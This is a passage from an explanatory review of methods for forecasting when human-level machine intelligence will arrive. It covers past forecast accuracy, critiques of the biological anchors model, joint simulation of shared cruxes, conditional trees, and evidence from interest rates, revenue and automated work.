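Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in some technologies, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times too high. The median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so pooling did cancel some errors. But they were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, which had an advantage because many of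 the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and views about long-term risks, so the results do not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. A further test comes in 2030, with the resolution of a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

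In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters erred in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. The computing errors are weak evidence about forecasts of training compute, because some of the questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

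The largest known miss in the researcher surveys was in mathematics. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. If the yearly chance had been constant, a median of 27 years would imply a 7% chance of success within three years. Experts still disagreed in 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of those in another survey that year gave an 81% chance of such a solution by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

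### Forecasts that were too fast

Some recent forecasts missed in the other direction. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the expected pace, and later data raised that estimate to about 75%. The biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey question they had chosen.

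ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes another case. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by August. Progress was faster than the historical rate, with horizons doubling about every 135 days instead of 210, but there was no large jump.

One striking partial result can also lead a forecaster to make a correction that may be larger than the original error. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By March, a model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours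 by December. But in November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her original number. METR used new and harder tasks, so its estimate doesn't settle which of her forecasts was better.

*AI 2027* had a similar reversal. It looked too fast for most of 2026, but Lifland and colleagues calculated that in November the speed-up from AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

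The resolved forecasts suggest that people have tended to underestimate AI's performance on well-defined tests and have sometimes overestimated how quickly other progress would follow. Prieto considered this explanation for the Metaculus results but doubted that measures such as the number of papers were relevant enough to support it. If the explanation is right, past underestimates of test scores do not show that forecast dates for HLMI are too late, because HLMI also requires abilities that current tests measure badly, and forecasters have much less of a track record on those.

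### Moravec, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and forecast human-level machine intelligence by 2010. Supercomputers had passed his estimate of the brain's processing power by then, but human-level intelligence had not followed. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of comparison to forecast 2029, and he was still forecasting that date in 2024.

In a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's biological anchors repeated Moravec's mistake. Brains and machines use energy so differently that nobody would predict a machine's abilities from its power consumption, and he thought the same was true of compute. A brain's processing shows how much compute one design needs, and engineers will probably build a different one.

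Cotra's model allows for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. He objected that a new method might use compute in an entirely different way, and that a smooth curve would not predict when someone would find it. Holden Karnofsky defended the anchors more modestly, arguing that they put bounds on the date and were never meant to pinpoint it.

The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that the model's dates were fairly stable. Even with slower growth in spending and slower algorithmic progress, four of the six anchors gave medians between 2030 and 2070 when each was given all the weight. This stability rebuts the charge that Cotra could have obtained any date she liked by changing the weights, but not Yudkowsky's objection. All the anchors assume that a biological quantity is informative about machines, and they would be wrong together if it isn't.

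Later events gave each side some support. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than the model predicted, and within two years Cotra moved her date twelve years earlier. But Sarma and colleagues attribute the earlier dates in updated versions of the model to faster growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. The model already included both quantities, so better inputs corrected much of the error without the kind of break in trend that Yudkowsky thought no curve could capture. His objection would look stronger if HLMI turned out to need a method that current trends do not reflect.

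### Is human-level AI always thirty years away?

Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", the observation that people always seem to put advanced AI about thirty years in the future. Cotra's forecast of 2052 was 32 years away when she published it. If forecasters first choose a number of years that feels comfortable and then find arguments for it, their agreement is very little evidence that they are right.

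The main data come from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who studied 95 predictions. They found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction, and that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had failed. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is limited. Most historical predictions were informal and had vague targets, so it is often unclear what the forecaster expected to happen. People who think AI is centuries away also have less reason to publish a date, which would make the published dates cluster nearer the present.

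Forecasters would not necessarily be irrational if they always predicted that HLMI was the same number of years away. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 3% chance of arriving each year should put the median arrival date about 23 years ahead, whether they are forecasting in 1990 or in 2010.

Recent forecasts have put human-level machine intelligence progressively fewer years away. The survey median for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Metaculus's forecast fell from about 50 years away to 7, and Cotra's fell from 32 to 18. If AI researchers had always said thirty years, their date would have moved later between 2016 and 2023, from 2046 to 2053, but it moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047. Moravec didn't keep to a fixed number of years either, since his date was 22 years away in 1988 and his new one was 41 years away in 1999. If current forecasters share errors, a habit of always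 naming the same number of years is probably not the main one.

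## How can forecasters allow for shared cruxes?

Forecasters can allow for a shared crux by entering it once in their calculations and using the same value in every method. The crux stays as uncertain as before, but they can see how much the methods' forecasts would change together if that value changed, and which forecasts to revise when they learn more about the crux.

### Drawing each shared value once

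A program simulates an uncertain forecast in thousands of runs, each time drawing a value for every uncertain input and calculating a date. In a joint simulation, it draws each shared input once per run and passes the same value to all the methods. If hardware improves slowly in a run, it does so for the compute-based forecast, the base rate in doublings and the time-horizon trend. Inputs that only one method uses, such as the weight on a biological anchor, get separate draws.

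Suppose three methods each forecast the wait until HLMI, and fast and slow hardware are equally likely. Each method's mean wait is 8 years with fast hardware and 16 with slow. The methods' other errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 6 years. In a joint simulation, the average of the three has a standard deviation of 5.3 years.

A forecaster who runs the methods separately and averages the results will often combine one method's date for slow hardware with another's date for fast hardware, even though hardware can't be both slow and fast. The standard deviation then appears to be 4.2 years. If the other errors are normally distributed, the chance that all three waits exceed 16 years appears to be 2.6%, but it is actually 6.3%.

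As explained earlier, a linear pool is the same whether the methods are run jointly or separately. Joint runs still let a forecaster who pools pick out the runs with slow hardware progress and see what every method forecasts in them.

In practice, the hard part is reconciling the methods' different measures of hardware. One method may use the largest training run, another a company's total research compute, and a third the world's stock of chips. A joint simulation needs a rule that connects these measures, such as one for how much a slowdown in chip production would limit the size of the largest run.

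### Splitting the variance

Forecasters can use the same simulation to measure how much a crux matters. The variance of a forecast is the variance between the cases' means plus the average variance within the cases. In the example, each case's mean for one method is 4 years from the overall mean of 12 years, so the variance between cases is 4², or 16. The variance within each case is 6², or 36. Hardware therefore accounts for 16/52 of the total variance, or 31%.

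Learning which hardware case is true would cut the standard deviation by only a sixth, from 7.2 years to 6, even though this crux accounts for almost a third of the variance.

A shared crux can account for a modest share of the variance in each method's forecast but most of the variance in their average. Averaging three methods reduces the other variance from 36 to 12 but leaves the 16 from hardware, whose share of the total rises from 31% to 57%.

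Variance shares can mislead when cruxes interact. Suppose it is equally likely that algorithms follow hardware or improve regardless of it, and the mean waits are as follows:

| | Algorithms improve regardless | Algorithms follow hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast hardware | 11 years | 5 years |
| Slow hardware | 13 years | 19 years |

The means for fast and slow hardware are still 8 and 16 years, but both columns average 12 years, so the link between hardware and algorithms accounts for none of the variance by itself. A forecaster who ranked cruxes by their separate shares would drop the link from the list, even though it determines whether slow hardware adds 2 years or 14. The interaction accounts for 9/52 of the variance, or 17%. Adding it to each crux's own share gives 48% for hardware and 17% for the link. These totals count the interaction twice, so they can add up to more than 100% across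 all the inputs.

An input can also have a small share because the forecaster is overconfident about it. If the forecaster is 95% sure of fast hardware, hardware's share falls from 31% to 8%, whether or not that confidence is justified. An input that the modeller holds fixed has a share of zero, as compute did in METR's sensitivity analysis.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Forecasters without a simulation can make conditional forecasts, such as "if compute grows at half its past rate until 2035, the chance of HLMI by 2040 is 40%". Suppose two forecasters agree on that, and on a 70% chance if compute keeps growing at its past rate. One thinks the past rate is 80% likely to continue, and the other thinks 20%, so their overall forecasts are 64% and 46%. They disagree only about compute growth, so data on training runs will show years before 2040 which of them was closer.

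A conditional question should specify why its condition holds. Compute might grow slowly because a war cut off the chip supply, or because AI disappointed its customers and investors left. The disappointment would also be evidence that current methods fall short, so it should lower a forecast of HLMI more than the war's effect on chip supply would. Specifying the cause matters most for governments. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials can't tell from a bare 20% chance of some event whether their own decisions would change it.

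A forecaster can also keep a model fixed and change its inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* does this by putting figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. One of the largest differences in inputs was how fast spending on training would grow. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%, starting from $35 million in 2024.

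Even with 11% annual growth, the most expensive run would cost only about $530 million in 2050. Sarma and colleagues estimate that leading runs already cost $100 million to $1 billion in early 2026. That is a good reason to set aside the 2065 date, and forecasters can see it without deciding whether the model is right.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters could ask about any number of conditions, but most would hardly change anyone's mind. At the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find more informative conditions in *Conditional Trees*. They studied the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but the method would also work for the date of HLMI.

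Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

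The researchers scored questions by the expected size of the change in belief, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question about an event that would change beliefs greatly but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

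The scores were low in absolute terms. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a poor response to them, scored 6.3%. A question on whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling scored 1.7%, and the best of the popular questions scored only 0.3%. The popular questions were also rather easy to beat, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions out of interest rather than for their usefulness in predicting something else.

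The bigger weakness is that the scores are eight people's guesses, often made quickly, about how they would change their minds. The researchers plan to check, starting in 2030, whether forecasters revise their forecasts as they expected. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened the best questions to the public, which should at least provide a larger sample.

The experts' averaged answers are also slightly inconsistent. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating MTAIR's approach, reproduces their tree. On average, the experts gave extinction a 17% chance. They gave a 37% chance to AI systems seriously restricting people's rights or property in some country by 2030, and put the chance of extinction at 31.6% if that happened and 14.3% if it didn't. The last three numbers imply an overall chance of 20.7%, not 17%. The two figures differ because the researchers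 averaged each part of the tree separately.

The score measures how much an answer would change a single forecast. To find shared cruxes, a forecaster would have to ask how much the answer would change each method's forecast, and look for questions that change several. The most informative questions also depend on who answers. In the same institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI found questions about alignment most informative, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often divide up the problem differently, so a common list of conditions may miss what separates them.

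Trees also grow quickly as cruxes are added. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no cruxes takes 1,024 conditional forecasts. A network like MTAIR's specifies only how each claim depends on the claims with arrows into it. If no claim has more than two incoming arrows, ten claims need at most 40 numbers.

### Interest rates

A different way to reduce shared error is to look for evidence that doesn't use the usual inputs. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. They argued, first in an online post and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push these rates up. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In a simple version of the theory:

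real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2 and investors see a 20% chance that growth will average 10% a year instead of 2%, expected growth rises from 2% to 3.6%, which raises the interest rate by 3.2 percentage points. Chow and his colleagues observed that interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

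Reading an interest rate doesn't require an estimate of how much compute a brain uses, but there is evidence against the theory linking rates to expectations about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which leading developers released models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases that moved Metaculus's date for general AI earlier, which is the opposite of what the theory seems to predict.

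Real rates have nevertheless risen. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many estimates of the long-run US rate are about one point higher than in 2020. They added up the changes in rates over the three days around each AI model release and found that rates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. AI news therefore doesn't explain the rise. News about monetary policy doesn't explain it either, but news about government deficits explains about a fifth of it.

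Falling yields could mean that investors expect less growth or less danger, but they could also fit fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain more generally that if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer.

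Economists therefore disagree even about whether earlier AI should raise or lower interest rates, and until they agree, rates are very weak evidence about when HLMI will arrive. Rates also share some inputs with other forecasts. Investors react to the same model releases as everyone else, and Andrews and Farboodi needed Metaculus to tell good news from bad. A boom in data-centre construction could raise rates by increasing the demand for capital, even if the resulting AI fell well short of HLMI.

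### Revenue

Forecasting from AI companies' revenue partly avoids the question of whether test scores measure the right abilities, because customers pay for work they find useful. The AI Futures Project calculated in December 2025 that if revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

The project gives this method some weight but points out that no earlier technology industry kept growing so fast, and that nobody knows what revenue would indicate general AI. Lowering the revenue threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 1.6 years, while halving the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, to about twofold a year, delays it by six years.

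AI companies' revenue growth also depends on compute, because they need chips to serve customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. A memory shortage would therefore slow growth in both revenue and compute. Competition could also keep revenue low by pushing down prices, even as machines took over most jobs. If AI does a job for a tenth of the old wage, revenue rises by only a tenth of that wage.

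### Automated work

The measure closest to the definition of HLMI is the amount of work that machines actually do. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI companies track the share of code and experiments their agents complete, how long those experiments run, how often they fail, and what kinds of research problems people give to agents.

The measurements have to be direct, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but surveys of staff using newer ones could be wrong in the same way. The companies have the best data, but they also have an interest in how the results look.

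This evidence needs no estimate of the brain's compute, and it tests whether skill in benchmarks carries over to work. But extrapolating it still depends on beliefs about intelligence. Suppose the automated share rises from 50% to 73% in a year. Measured from the 50% point, it would reach 99% in about two years on a straight line, but in 4.6 years on the S-shaped curve in METR's simpler model. Choosing between the two curves requires judging how hard the last tasks are. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to general AI or very far from it.

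### Is an elaborate model worth building?

One objection is that nobody can estimate the correlations. There are no HLMI outcomes to measure forecast errors against. Even if two methods had each made ten comparable forecasts that had all resolved, and their errors had a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

A joint simulation avoids this problem by calculating the correlation from the inputs the methods share, but it can only include cruxes that someone has thought of. In the hardware example, the calculated correlation is 0.31. If the modeller has missed another shared crux that accounts for 16 of the remaining 36 units of variance, the true correlation is 0.62.

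Forecasters' judgment can also be hidden in the parameters of large models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Its December 2025 revision moved the date of automated coding about three to five years later, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence about AI. Eli Lifland then adjusted the model's median of late 2030 to mid 2032 for his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data.

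The defence of explicit models is that forecasts made by intuition alone leave even more assumptions hidden. Critics can replace a guess in a public model and see how the forecast changes, as the run of the Direct Approach with tournament inputs shows, but they can't do that with a date someone reached by intuition.

A sceptic could also skip the model and keep the combined range at least as wide as a typical single method's. In the hardware example, this rule gives a standard deviation of 7.2 years. The right figure is 5.3, or 6.2 with the missing crux included, so the rule makes the range too wide rather than too narrow. That seems good enough for someone who only wants a range of dates, provided the single methods' ranges are well calibrated. But forecasters can't use the rule to work out how to revise their forecasts when hardware progress slows. They can do that with a joint model that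 has a handful of cruxes, which is much easier to check than one with dozens.

### MTAIR's missing numbers

MTAIR's graph was well suited to joint simulation because its aliases would let every module use the same sampled value for hardware progress. However, the team lacked numbers to put into the graph.

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the post that describes the plan, explains why the team hesitated to collect experts' estimates. Asking for a date is unhelpful if experts mean different things by HLMI or reject the concept. The team therefore began with the card-sorting exercise, but had not worked out how to summarise its results. It also doubted that the numbers would be very useful, and thought the map of disagreements might be more valuable.

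The post raises two issues that any successor would face. First, an expert's forecast for hardware may depend on whether early AI speeds up the economy. If it does, the graph needs a new arrow as well as a new number. Second, the team planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the chance that the model's structure was wrong or that long-range forecasting doesn't work. These are the broadest shared cruxes, because they affect every method in the model.

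One option in the post, averaging experts' opinions node by node, could remove the correlation that a joint simulation is meant to keep. Suppose HLMI by 2040 needs both fast hardware and easy improvements in intelligence. One expert gives each a 90% chance, the other gives each 10%, and both treat the two as independent. Averaging by node gives 50% for each, and so 25% for both. Running the model once per expert gives 81% and 1%, which average to 41%. The second procedure is better because it keeps each expert's beliefs together.

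### Testing the models and varying the methods

Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to routinely challenge influential forecasting models. They recommend that independent teams rebuild the biological anchors model and vary its main parameters, and that "red teams" construct scenarios in which a forecast fails. They also propose a public record of the assumptions in each leading model. This record may be the most useful of their proposals for dealing with shared cruxes, and the easiest to carry out, because readers could quickly see which models use the same figure for compute or the brain.

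They also call for competing models with different structures, to find out whether agreement reflects a real signal or "shared blind spots". They would bring in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and keep forecasting institutions independent of the companies whose progress they predict. They admit that much of this work would come too late if AI advances as fast as some company leaders expect.

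Forecasters from different professions will add less variety if they all rely on the same language models. Sarma and colleagues disclose that they used three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to write most of the first draft of their review, which people then checked and revised. If forecasters increasingly use the same few models to read the literature, a mistake those models share could affect every forecasting method at once.
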